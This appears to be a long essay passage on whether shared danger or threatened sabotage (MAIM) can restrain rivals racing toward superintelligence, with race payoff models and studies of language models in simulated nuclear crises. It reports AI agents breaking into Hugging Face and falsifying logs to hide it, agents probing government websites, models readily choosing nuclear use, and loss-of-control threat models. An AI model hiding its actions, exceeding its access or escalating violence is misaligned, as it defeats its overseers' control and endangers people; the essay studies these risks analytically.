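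The weaker claim is harder to test, because if leaders can resist pressure, its defenders can dismiss every failed prediction as an exception. Waltz did something like this with NATO, the Western military alliance. Realists had expected it to end with the Cold War, and when it expanded instead, he wrote that they had underestimated "America's folly". A claim about pressure is useful only if it predicts how most leaders will behave, so that enough exceptions would count against it.

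Allison's work is strong evidence against determinism. If governments act through routines and bargaining, two governments in the same position may do different things. Dobbs thinks even Allison's models are too neat, because they focus on governments and leave out chance events and people such as Castro. If he is right, determinism is even less plausible.

Allison's work is a much weaker challenge to the claim about pressure. Officials can argue over the best response to a danger because they all take it seriously. His account of routines even supports half of the two-effects view, since routines like the one that probably lay behind the Atlas test launch can cause accidents. He does show that the pressure on a government is not enough to predict its policy. In October 1962, the danger of nuclear war gave any president a good reason to look for a settlement, but he could still start with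 a blockade or an air strike, which were not equally safe.

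## Whether shared danger from AI could restrain rivals

Kennedy and Khrushchev held back partly because each believed a nuclear war would ruin his own country as well as the other's. Zwetsloot and Dafoe hope that a similar recognition could help countries competing in artificial intelligence (AI). They point out that rivals have sometimes cooperated once their leaders saw that a danger threatened them all. The United States and the Soviet Union did so when they limited missile defences in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.

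The AI danger most like nuclear war is loss of control over superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks. Nobody knows whether such a system is possible. If it is, it might pursue goals its developers never intended, and they might be unable to stop it. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) argue that such a loss of control would threaten both the developer's country and its rivals.

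### How AI compares with nuclear weapons

Restraint in 1962 depended on six conditions: war would harm both sides, both leaders believed this, they could foresee the harm, it would come too quickly for them to change their minds, only a few people had to decide, and a leader who held back kept his country reasonably safe. Advanced AI meets some of these conditions much better than others.

Losing control of AI would harm both sides, but some uses of AI would not. Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe the worry that AI could help a country find and destroy its rival's missiles and submarines. In a crisis, the rival might then strike first for fear of losing its weapons. In that case, AI would weaken the restraint that nuclear weapons already provide.

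It is also harder to convince people that the harm from AI is real. People in 1962 knew that a hydrogen bomb could destroy a city. In surveys of AI researchers that Roussel and colleagues cite, between 38 and 51 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophe such as permanent loss of human control. About half or more put the risk lower, and the surveys did not cover the politicians who might have to order a halt.

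Khrushchev could read reports of nuclear tests, but nobody can test a loss of control over superintelligence and then study the damage. Smaller incidents are the nearest substitute. In 2026 nearly 700 AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks without supervision, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that the agents ran on models from the American company OpenAI and falsified logs to hide what they had done. The break-in is good evidence that developers can lose control of today's systems, but weaker evidence of a coming catastrophe. An optimist can reply that people discovered the attack and no catastrophe followed.

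A nuclear war could have destroyed both countries within hours, whereas an AI race takes years, and at each stage a developer can plan to stop after the next model. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats defeat by a more capable rival as an immediate risk and loss of control over AI as a later one. Leaders in October 1962 did not have to weigh two such risks against each other, because war with the rival was itself the shared catastrophe.

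More people make the decisions, too. Roussel and colleagues think it is reasonable to analyse the race as a contest between two states, because two countries have so much of the computing power and talent. But in the United States, several competing companies choose how fast to go, and a president who became as frightened as Kennedy would still have to make all of them stop.

### Why stopping alone does not make a country safe

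A president who decides not to fire his missiles avoids the danger of firing them, and because he keeps them, his rival still has a strong reason not to attack. But if he stops his country's AI project, the rival's project continues. The rival may then gain a decisive advantage, or lose control of a system that harms both countries, and the president will have given up some of his ability to prevent either.

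Military planners already reason this way about less powerful AI. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote Bob Work, a former American deputy defense secretary, who knew that autonomous weapons could cause serious accidents. He thought the United States would adopt them only if its adversaries did and gained an advantage by "operating at machine speed".

An AI race therefore resembles the nuclear arms race more than the Cuban missile crisis, and mutual vulnerability did not stop the arms race. The evidence supports the nuclear revolution thesis better on crises than on arms races, but what the thesis says about arms races is more relevant if AI is dangerous to build as well as to use.

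The making of the first atomic bomb is a closer precedent, because the experiment itself seemed dangerous. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) recall in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that in 1942 the physicist Edward Teller thought a nuclear reaction might ignite the atmosphere or the oceans and destroy all complex life. His calculations were wrong, but the physicists went ahead with the first test in 1945 while some worry remained. Stafford and colleagues attribute the decision to use the technology partly to fear of a German bomb. That fear explains the start of the project better than it explains the test, since Germany had surrendered two months before the test.

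### A race between two countries

Suppose two countries must each decide whether to race towards superintelligence or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 0. A country that races alone or wins a race gets 10, and the other gets −5. If both race, each has an even chance of winning. Racing can also cause a catastrophe, in which case each country gets −100 instead. The probability of catastrophe is *r* if one country races and 2*r* if both do.

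A country's expected result is then:

- racing alone: 10(1 − r) − 100r
- racing against a rival who also races: 2.5(1 − 2r) − 200r
- holding back while the rival races: −5(1 − r) − 100r

The 2.5 is the average of winning 10 and losing 5.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Race, r = 5% | 4.5 | −7.75 |
| Hold back, r = 5% | 0 | −9.75 |
| Race, r = 10% | −1 | −18 |
| Hold back, r = 10% | 0 | −14.5 |

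When *r* is 5 per cent, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. Both countries therefore race and expect to lose 7.75, although both would get 0 if they held back, which is a prisoner's dilemma. When *r* is 10 per cent, holding back is better whatever the rival does, so neither country needs a treaty or much trust.

Between about 6.8 and 9.1 per cent, a country does best by racing if its rival holds back and by holding back if its rival races. Each therefore has a reason to convince the other that it will race no matter what. This is the contest of nerve that Schelling described, and it might be more dangerous than either government intends.

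Restraint depends on what each country believes about *r*, since neither can observe it. Suppose *r* is 10 per cent, but one government thinks it is 5. The better-informed government holds back and the mistaken one races, so both countries still face a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe. If no catastrophe occurs, the mistaken government wins the prize.

The penalty for losing matters as much as the risk. If the loser gets −20 instead of −5, perhaps because it expects the winner to dominate it, holding back at a 10 per cent risk is no longer always best. If its rival races, a country can expect −28 if it holds back and −24 if it races too. It should still hold back if its rival does, but now it has to trust the rival to do so.

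### What the published models assume

Researchers have built more detailed models of such races, and much of their disagreement comes from how bad they assume losing would be. In an influential 2016 model by Stuart Armstrong and colleagues, several competitors choose how much safety to give up for speed. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) lists the payoffs as 1 for the winner of a safe race, 1 minus its "enmity" towards the winner for a loser, and 0 for everyone after a disaster. Even at the highest enmity, a disaster is only as bad as losing, so the model leaves out the preference that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev.

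*Some Simple Economics of AGI* leaves even less room for restraint. It defines a country's security as its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's, so slowing down to improve safety always makes a country less secure if its rival races. This conclusion follows mainly because the definition leaves out catastrophe and describes a government that cares only about its relative position.

Roussel and colleagues model a race in which catastrophe can be much worse than defeat. Each state either pauses, which carries no risk, or races, at an assumed 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. If leaders consider the harm from catastrophe small enough, both states race, especially when they are nearly level. If they consider it large enough, both pause. Between these extremes, both states may prefer a joint pause but distrust each other, or the state ahead may pause while the one behind races to overtake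 it. Two of the researchers work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence. The model's logic does not depend on their affiliation, but the 15 per cent figure comes from surveys of opinion, and nobody has measured the real risk.

Stafford and colleagues, by contrast, find that a closer race can be safer when the rivals are bitter enemies. In their model, two states gradually learn how to build a technology and decide each period whether to use it or wait until they understand it better. A more capable version makes its user more likely to win but is also more likely to cause a disaster. When the two are bitter enemies and the laggard is not far behind, the laggard cuts corners because it has no other way to win, so the shared risk falls if it catches up. When the enmity is milder or the laggard is much weaker, catching up makes the race more dangerous.

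Chris McGuire, a former American official quoted by VOA, thinks the United States is ahead in AI but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. If the two are also bitter enough rivals, they are in roughly the position *Safety Not Guaranteed* identifies as dangerous.

In a model by Stafford and colleagues, better safety research does not always reduce the risk, because a modest improvement can tempt a state to use a riskier version of the technology that it would otherwise have left alone. Greater enmity never reduces the risk. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) therefore look for a bargain that both sides would want to keep, in which the laggard gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Kennedy and Khrushchev's settlement was also an exchange, but it did not require either of them to help the other catch up.

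The most recent model, in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), concerns two profit-seeking firms, though Fudenberg and Koh think it might also apply to the United States and China. Each firm chooses at every moment how fast to develop AI, while safety research advances at a fixed speed *g*, a fraction of the firms' maximum. There is no danger as long as neither firm gets ahead of safety research. Once one does, a disaster that would end both firms' profits can happen at any time.

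Let α be the rate at which a firm's profit grows with its own capability, and β the rate at which it shrinks with its rival's. If both firms slow to the speed of safety research, g, each gives up profit growth of (1 − g)(α − β). A firm that slows alone gives up (1 − g)α. If the effective rate of disaster is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race. If it is above (1 − g)α, racing is no longer stable, because a firm can gain by slowing even while its rival races. In between, either racing or joint restraint can last.

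In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the two thresholds are 0.5 and 1 and the rate of disaster is 0.9. A firm slightly in the lead earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit if it slows down while its rival keeps racing, and 0.3448 if it races at once. This small difference is enough to keep the race going. The range in which firms need to trust each other has a width of (1 − g)β, so it widens as a rival's progress does more harm.

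Joint restraint also depends on seeing what the other side is doing. Fudenberg and Koh show that restraint is harder to sustain if a firm can hide a new system before releasing it. *Information Hazards in AI Races* argues that a competitor who overestimates its rival may put too much into capability and too little into safety. In a crisis, the same kind of error can make leaders more careful. The CIA's overestimate of Soviet missiles in 1962 was a reason for caution.

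### What companies and governments did in 2026

Several AI companies slowed some of their work in 2026. OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, according to Axios (*OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, August 2026). Anthropic, one of its main competitors, wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. The Associated Press reported in September that OpenAI had again stopped training its latest models after its agents probed American government websites.

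These pauses count against the claim that no company will slow down while its rivals keep going. They are much weaker evidence that fear of a shared catastrophe restrains anyone. A company whose agents break into other people's computers faces lawsuits, angry customers and investigations. VOA notes that Australia also accused an OpenAI agent of breaching a government health data portal. Such consequences are good reasons to stop and fix the problem, even for an executive who thinks superintelligence is harmless. A company also loses little of its lead by pausing for a few weeks.

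The evidence that shared danger restrains AI companies would be stronger if one stopped for a long time while a competitor overtook it, or if private records showed that its leaders feared a catastrophe more than losing. Historians can compare Khrushchev's letters with what he told the Presidium, but outsiders studying AI companies have to rely mostly on the companies' own explanations.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published "We Must Pace the Frontier", which called for slower AI development so that safety research could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh report that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon voiced support. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter urging the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI.

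A country may support a joint slowdown without being willing to slow down alone. In the invented race, a country that thinks the risk is 5 per cent would welcome an agreement, since 0 is better than −7.75, but would keep racing until it got one. The executives' support therefore suggests that they see some shared danger, but it doesn't suggest that they think the danger is large enough to make stopping alone worthwhile.

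Critics such as Cory Doctorow have warned that government intervention could mainly protect the companies that are already ahead. The risk is real, because a slowdown could make it harder for newcomers to catch up. But it does not show that the executives are insincere, and their motives are hard to separate. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms hold back because they want profits, which a disaster would end.

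Governments have been less willing to slow down. Donald Trump, the American president, and Xi Jinping, China's president, agreed to an alert system for AI incidents at the White House in September. But Trump also said then that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He may think the risk is small or that losing to China would be worse, and either belief would lead him to race.

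The two governments also agreed to a continuing dialogue on the risks and benefits of superintelligence. According to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), the White House gave no start date for the alert channel and did not specify which incidents would call for its use. Paul Triolo, a specialist on China and technology, told VOA that both countries would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents. McGuire thinks the September agreement may already be close to the most the relationship allows.

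On 10 November Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said the dialogue would guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. He planned to advance the talks at a meeting in Shenzhen later that month, but said they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences.

The dialogue is probably the best evidence that the two governments see a shared danger, because they have little commercial reason to warn each other about accidents. It resembles the hotline set up after the Cuban crisis, which made misunderstandings less likely but did not limit weapons. The agreement does not require either government to slow AI development, so it is weak evidence of how much either would give up for safety. Some strategists would rather restrain rivals by threatening to sabotage their AI projects.

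### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

AI might also affect restraint by advising leaders in a nuclear crisis. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of two nuclear-armed powers. They played 21 games over 329 turns, and each model played one of those games against a copy of itself.

On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which could differ. They chose at the same time from 30 options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. To simulate accidents, the program occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more violent one without telling the opponent.

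The models used nuclear weapons far more readily than any leader since 1945. Claude used at least tactical nuclear weapons in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, Claude never did, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because an accident escalated an already extreme choice. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 per cent of nuclear moves.

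GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. No model in these simulated crises ever chose even a minimal concession, whereas concessions by both Kennedy and Khrushchev ended the Cuban missile crisis.

Payne's results do not refute the nuclear revolution thesis. The thesis depends on nuclear war being unwinnable, but every game had a winner, and two ended with a decisive nuclear strike on the final turn. A leader who can win a nuclear war has less reason for caution. The instructions also encouraged boldness, for example with a warning to a rising power that its opportunity might not come again. Payne did not have people play the same games, so the rules may explain some of the aggression.

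A larger study found much less nuclear use. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) put 151 scenarios to eight models, including GPT-5.2, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the models could choose not to escalate, to threaten conventional or nuclear force, or to use either. Every model chose to use nuclear force in less than 2 per cent of its answers, but the models chose to threaten it in 8 to 22 per cent.

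The format Jensen and colleagues used probably explains part of the contrast with Payne's results. They asked one question at a time, so a model never faced defeat after a long struggle, and it could always choose not to escalate. They also left out negotiation and requests for more information, which mattered greatly in 1962. Neither study shows how a model would behave in a real crisis.

The answers were also unstable. Jensen and colleagues put each question to each model five times, and all five answers matched for only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. For 24 per cent, the five answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear options. An official who consulted a model only once might therefore mistake a chance answer for a considered judgement.

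The models' advice also varied with how the question was posed. Averaged across the models, the share of nuclear threats and nuclear use was 31 per cent when they advised North Korea and about 10 per cent when they advised the United States. Some of that gap may reflect real differences in doctrine. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and the option of a strategic nuclear strike raised the share for three of the eight models, by 4 to 8 percentage points. Jensen and colleagues also cite *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), which found that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese.

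AI models can also give conflicting answers about arms races. In one scenario from *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a defence minister had to decide whether to limit autonomous weapons or speed up their development. Claude Opus 4.5 chose to limit them, while Grok 4.1 Fast chose to speed up. This is only one scenario, but it suggests that two governments with different AI advisers might get opposite advice about the same race.

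Aggressive advice need not lead to war if a person still makes the final decision. Throughout the Cuban crisis, Taylor recommended an attack, and Kennedy turned him down. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed countries have said in some form that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to Jensen and colleagues. But Kennedy had almost a week to question his advisers, and a leader with only minutes would find it harder to reject a confident recommendation.

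If a language model made the decision itself, the nuclear revolution thesis would give little reason to expect restraint. The thesis relies on a leader's fear for his country, and a model has no country to lose. Developers might train a model to be cautious, but mutual vulnerability would not cause that caution.

A government might even see an advantage in giving up control. Payne cites recent experiments by Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz, which suggest that nuclear threats may be more credible when an automated system backs them, because people have less control over the outcome. An automated launch system could work much like the black box in Schelling's thought experiment, which could start a war that its owner was unable to stop.

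## Whether the threat of sabotage could restrain AI rivals

Fear of a shared catastrophe may not be enough to restrain AI rivals, so some strategists have looked for a threat that would. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed that governments deter each other by threatening to sabotage any AI project that looks like a bid for dominance. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), deliberately echoing MAD. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI.

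### Why a rival would be afraid either way

A government that learns its rival is close to building superintelligence has reason to stop the project, even if it has no idea whether the rival is more likely to keep or lose control of the AI. If the rival loses control, the AI may destroy both countries. If the rival keeps control, it may invent weapons that let it dominate everyone else. Hendrycks and his co-authors compare a country that alone had superintelligence to the Conquistadors facing the Aztecs.

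*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that the danger would be greatest during an "intelligence recursion", in which AIs do AI research without people. The paper's example is 10,000 copies of a system that works at 100 times human speed. Even if overall progress became only ten times faster, a decade of work would take a year. If another country started its own recursion six months later, the leader would already have made five years of progress.

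Under the proposal, governments would respond in increasingly serious steps, starting with espionage, then covertly sabotaging a project, then openly attacking data centres or their power supply with cyberweapons. If that failed, they might bomb the data centres or threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think bombing would probably be unnecessary. They also think a country could not easily protect its project. Building a large data centre underground would take three to five times as long as usual, and the whole project would cost several hundred billion dollars.

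*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that AI powers already face the threat of sabotage from their rivals, with or without a treaty, but that governments would have to work to keep this standoff stable. Rivals would tell each other in advance what they would attack and how they would escalate, so that nobody mistook a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. They would build data centres far from cities and allow inspections to distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary commercial services. They would also agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the superpowers agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences. The standoff would buy time until governments had better ways to check on each other.

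### Whether AI could expose hidden nuclear forces

Part of the fear is that superintelligence would undo nuclear deterrence. A country with far better AI might find its rival's hidden missiles and submarines and build defences against any that survived a first strike. The rival would then lose its second-strike capability, and the mutual vulnerability that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev would be gone.

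Little direct evidence exists, so both sides argue mainly from how hard the task would be. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) described the problem for mobile missiles before today's AI systems existed. An attacker has to find and follow all of a country's launchers, and do it quickly enough to strike them before they move.

The political scientist James Fearon argues that even very advanced AI will not make a reliable disarming strike or a perfect defence possible. A defender can use decoys, move its forces at random, cut its systems off from outside networks and keep several ways to deliver its weapons. The attacker can never test the whole operation against a real enemy. Fearon's chapter appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection that the research organization RAND published with Perry World House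 at the University of Pennsylvania.

As in the earlier example of 40 weapons, destroying every weapon is very hard unless they share a weakness. AI might exploit such a weakness, which is a better reason to worry than a gradual improvement in tracking. A sensor that exposed one submarine might expose them all, and a successful cyberattack on the command system could leave every crew without orders.

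Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, review both sides and note that AI might also make nuclear forces harder to destroy. They doubt that anyone can predict what superintelligence would do, and repeat a comparison with gorillas wondering how people might defeat them. Their doubt is a fair reason not to treat Fearon's conclusion as certain, but it is not evidence that a disarming strike would work.

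RAND's Karl Mueller (not John Mueller, who doubted that nuclear weapons kept the peace) argues in the same collection as Fearon that stability depends on what leaders expect AI to do. A government that wrongly believed AI would soon reveal where its submarines were might attack first. It might also put its forces on alert, as both superpowers did in 1962, making an accident more likely.

### How MAIM differs from MAD

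The names suggest that MAIM and MAD work in the same way, but the threats are quite different.

| | MAD | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What does the threat endanger? | The attacker's whole society | At first, only an AI project |
| When must a government carry it out? | After a nuclear attack | Before the project succeeds |
| Can the government repeat it? | Probably not, after an all-out war | Yes, and it may have to, because projects can recover |
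| Can both sides see the trigger? | Usually, because a nuclear attack is hard to mistake | Not reliably, because AI progress is partly hidden |
| Does the attacker escape retaliation? | No, if the victim has a second-strike capability | Perhaps, if nobody can identify the attacker |

Under MAD, states threaten to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM they threaten a preventive attack on a project that has not yet harmed anyone. The difference matters most when a leader is unsure what is happening. If his nuclear forces can survive a first strike, he can wait for better information and still retaliate. Under MAIM, he may lose his chance to act if he waits too long.

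*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) expresses the value of a second strike mathematically. Let *V* be the gain from a nuclear first strike that disarms the enemy, π the chance that it does, *D* the damage from retaliation if it does not, and *I* the fixed cost of striking. An attack is worthwhile only if

V > (I + (1 − π)D) / π

When π is 0.9 and *I* is 1, a first strike is worthwhile only if the prize is worth more than about 12, assuming retaliation would do 100 in damage. If retaliation would do 1,000 in damage, the prize has to be worth more than about 112. More destructive weapons therefore make a first strike less attractive.

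In the model's AI race, by contrast, the size of a possible catastrophe does not affect whether a country deploys its AI, because waiting does not make the catastrophe less likely. The model assumes that whoever first builds controllable AI will dominate everyone else, an assumption that makes waiting look as bad as possible. MAIM is meant to make waiting safer by giving a country that holds back a way to stop its rival.

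In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) accept that MAIM depends on acting first, and compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. The comparison helps show that governments do attack dangerous projects, but Iran had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate. Hendrycks and his co-authors mention that the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, but China still tested a bomb in 1964. Unlike Iran, China could now respond to an attack on its data centres with nuclear weapons.

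### Whether governments could see the danger in time

MAIM works only if rivals can tell roughly how close each other's projects are to superintelligence. Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) gives four reasons to doubt that they can.

He argues first that the easiest things to count, such as chips and data centres, are an unreliable guide to progress. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a model that cost much less to develop than comparable American ones, partly because of better algorithms, which satellites cannot photograph. Progress might also come too suddenly for spies to report it in time, or take place in many laboratories at once. The espionage that MAIM requires could also increase tension, because a spy who can measure a rival's progress can often steal its secrets too.

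Arnold thinks these problems could lead a government to miss a real breakthrough and then face a rival it can no longer resist, or to mistake a harmless project for a dangerous one and attack it. Worse, each side knows that the other might make these mistakes. If American officials believe that China is about to attack their data centres because of bad information, they have a reason to attack first.

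Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor information would be dangerous in any race to superintelligence, and that MAIM would at least encourage inspections and regular communication. They expect a recursion to take months or years, leaving time to respond. They are right that abandoning MAIM would not improve anyone's intelligence, but a misreading does more harm when both governments have planned an attack in advance and think they may have to carry it out quickly.

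Inspections would help, but AI is much harder to inspect than a missile. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) cite a Cold War treaty that banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked identical from the outside. Inspectors could tell them apart by measuring the neutrons their warheads gave off. No instrument can show what harm an AI system might do in a way that every expert accepts.

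### Whether losing a project is punishment enough

*Refining MAIM*, an essay by David Abecassis for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), lists seven conditions that deterrence has to meet. Three are about the red line, the act that would trigger a response. A country must be unable to do what is forbidden without crossing the line, its rival must be able to see when it crosses, and both must know where the line is. The rival must also be able and willing to carry out its threat. The threatened harm must be greater than the expected gain, and the country's leaders must take harms and gains into account.

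Abecassis thinks the lack of a good red line is MAIM's biggest problem. Hendrycks has suggested drawing the line at fully automated AI research, but companies can approach that gradually without taking an obvious final step. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI coding agents already play a crucial part in AI engineering. By the time a rival was certain that the research no longer depended on people, it might be too late to respond. The plan for inspections is also circular, because the threat of sabotage is meant to persuade rivals to accept inspectors, but without inspectors a government cannot tell when to threaten sabotage.

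He also doubts that sabotage would cause more than a delay. Developers can often restore an earlier version of a damaged model. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's nuclear centrifuges, probably affected only about 11 per cent of those it could have reached. In the simulations Abecassis had seen, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other, but this only slowed them down.

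RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) made a related objection in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a week or so after the proposal appeared. They argued that a country that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project a rival destroys, so it might as well go ahead.

Suppose, for illustration, that a country gets 0 if it gives up, gains 100 if it builds superintelligence, and loses 5 in wasted effort if sabotage stops it. Trying is worthwhile if its chance of success is above about 4.8 per cent, so its rivals would have to stop it more than 95 times out of 100 to deter it. If they could also impose further punishment, raising the loss to 50, the country would give up unless its chance of success was above about 33 per cent. Less reliable sabotage would then be enough, but the rivals would have to threaten something much closer to war.

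Abecassis describes this as a shift from deterrence by denial, which makes an act likely to fail, to deterrence by punishment, which threatens to harm whoever commits the act even if it succeeds. He would prefer to draw the red line much earlier, for example at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres, which are easier to see and stop. However, countries would then also have to delay some useful AI.

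Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't completely stop a determined rival. Sabotage would slow the rival and force it to spend money on protection. Tying the threat to especially risky methods might persuade it to choose safer ones. They accept that inspections could support earlier red lines, so they disagree with Abecassis less than they seem to.

They also deny that a red line has to be precise. American generals have hinted that they might answer a devastating cyberattack on the country's infrastructure with nuclear weapons. Nobody knows exactly how bad the attack would have to be, yet no rival has brought down the power grid. This is a reasonable point about vague threats, but it works less well for MAIM, because a government can tell that it is attacking a power grid, whereas a company may not know when its research has become too automated for a foreign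 rival to tolerate.

### Whether anyone would carry out the threat

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney argue against MAIM on the grounds that the same American nuclear threat could deter the saboteur. If China disabled an American AI project with a cyberattack, it would risk nuclear retaliation, and its leaders might prefer to take their chances with American superintelligence. The United States could further discourage an attack by protecting its data centres and promising to retaliate.

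Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney think mutual assured destruction (MAD) works because the trigger is clear, governments can see an attack coming and know who launched it, their weapons would survive it, and retaliation would almost certainly succeed. Nuclear weapons also do not launch themselves, and both sides understand all of this. In their view, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) lacks some of these features and may lack the rest. Governments treat training an AI model as normal business and bombing a data centre as an outrage, and MAIM would require them to change both views.

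They are also not convinced that superintelligence would bring world domination. In 2025, they put China only about six months behind the United States and thought China could probably steal an American model if it wanted to. A country that expects to catch up has much less reason to risk a war.

Hendrycks and Khoja respond that a small gap could become a large one during a recursion. They expect attitudes to change as governments learn more, and note that MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930. They also call it a mistake to judge MAIM by the standards of retaliation, because a country can expect its project to be sabotaged without knowing who would do it.

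The point about attribution is correct, but a victim that cannot tell who attacked it may punish the wrong country or mistake an ordinary breakdown for an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja say less about the risk of retaliation against the saboteur, which seems the more serious objection.

Rendall and colleagues take a position between the two sides. They find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war over a nuclear-armed rival's apparently harmless research, especially while many officials regard superintelligence as science fiction. But they cite the Cuban missile crisis as evidence that a country may risk nuclear war to keep its rival from gaining a decisive advantage. A country would be more likely to take that risk if recursive self-improvement were plainly under way. The threat might therefore become credible only when very little time remained to bargain.

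In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that AI projects may become very resistant to cyberattacks and other covert sabotage. Governments could then threaten only missile strikes, which would make the standoff much more dangerous.

### Making AI projects harder to attack

RAND researchers have since developed strategies to protect AI projects from attack. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, repeats the group's warning that MAIM could produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". He argues that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of relevant targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. He recommends that both countries instead promise not to attack each other's AI projects, watch each other closely, avoid falling far behind, and make their data centres and essential services more resilient.

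Michael Mazarr's plan depends partly on superintelligence arriving through many small advances, and much earlier in some fields than in others, so that no single advance would give one country complete control. If he is right, the emergency MAIM is designed for may never come. But a promise not to attack would be much harder to keep if progress were sudden.

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also proposes making AI systems and their supporting infrastructure more resilient. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most cognitive tasks at least as well as people. The strategy aims to discourage attacks without interrupting American progress, and it draws on developments that made the Cold War nuclear rivalry more stable.

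RAND's Mazarr and Hendrycks's group draw almost opposite lessons from nuclear history. Cold War stability required weapons that could survive an attack, but it also required cities to remain vulnerable. Mazarr treats data centres like missile submarines, because everyone is safer when nobody is tempted to attack them. Hendrycks and his co-authors treat data centres like cities, whose vulnerability discourages aggression.

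A data centre is valuable, so its owner fears losing it, but it may also be where a rival is building the means to dominate others. Protecting it removes the temptation to attack early, which helps if the main danger is a war over AI. But it also protects a reckless project. If the greater danger is losing control of AI, protecting data centres does not solve the problem on its own.

### What October 1962 suggests

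A MAIM attack would be more like the air strike on Cuba that Kennedy rejected than the Soviet retaliation he feared. McNamara supported the strike only if it came before any of the missiles were working, and a superintelligence project would put rivals under the same pressure to attack before it was too late.

The crisis also suggests that leaders grow more cautious about attacking as they come to expect retaliation. The United States and China can now both retaliate with nuclear weapons, so their leaders would have good reason to avoid bombing each other's data centres. That caution would help prevent a war, but it would also weaken MAIM, because a leader who knew his rival was afraid to attack could continue his own AI project.

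Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) might restrain AI rivals in the way Schelling described. A limited cyberattack, like Kennedy's blockade, could show that a government was serious and leave the other side time to respond. Each further step would add some risk of a war that neither side wanted, so both might decide to negotiate.

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) would probably reproduce both the restraint and the accident risk of 1962, though the accident risk is easier to predict. The missiles in Cuba were visible from the air, and removing them was a clear way to end the confrontation. But a government that agreed to stop an AI project could not easily prove that it had deleted every copy of the system.

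### How one false alarm could spread

Arnold imagines China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud computing service and American officials mistaking this for a race to superintelligence.

American analysts notice the chips but cannot see what China plans to do with them. Suppose that only one in 20 build-ups like this is part of a superintelligence project. Such a project would trigger a warning 90 per cent of the time, but an ordinary cloud service would also trigger one 20 per cent of the time. When the warning comes, the chance that the project is dangerous is

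(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.2) ≈ 19 per cent

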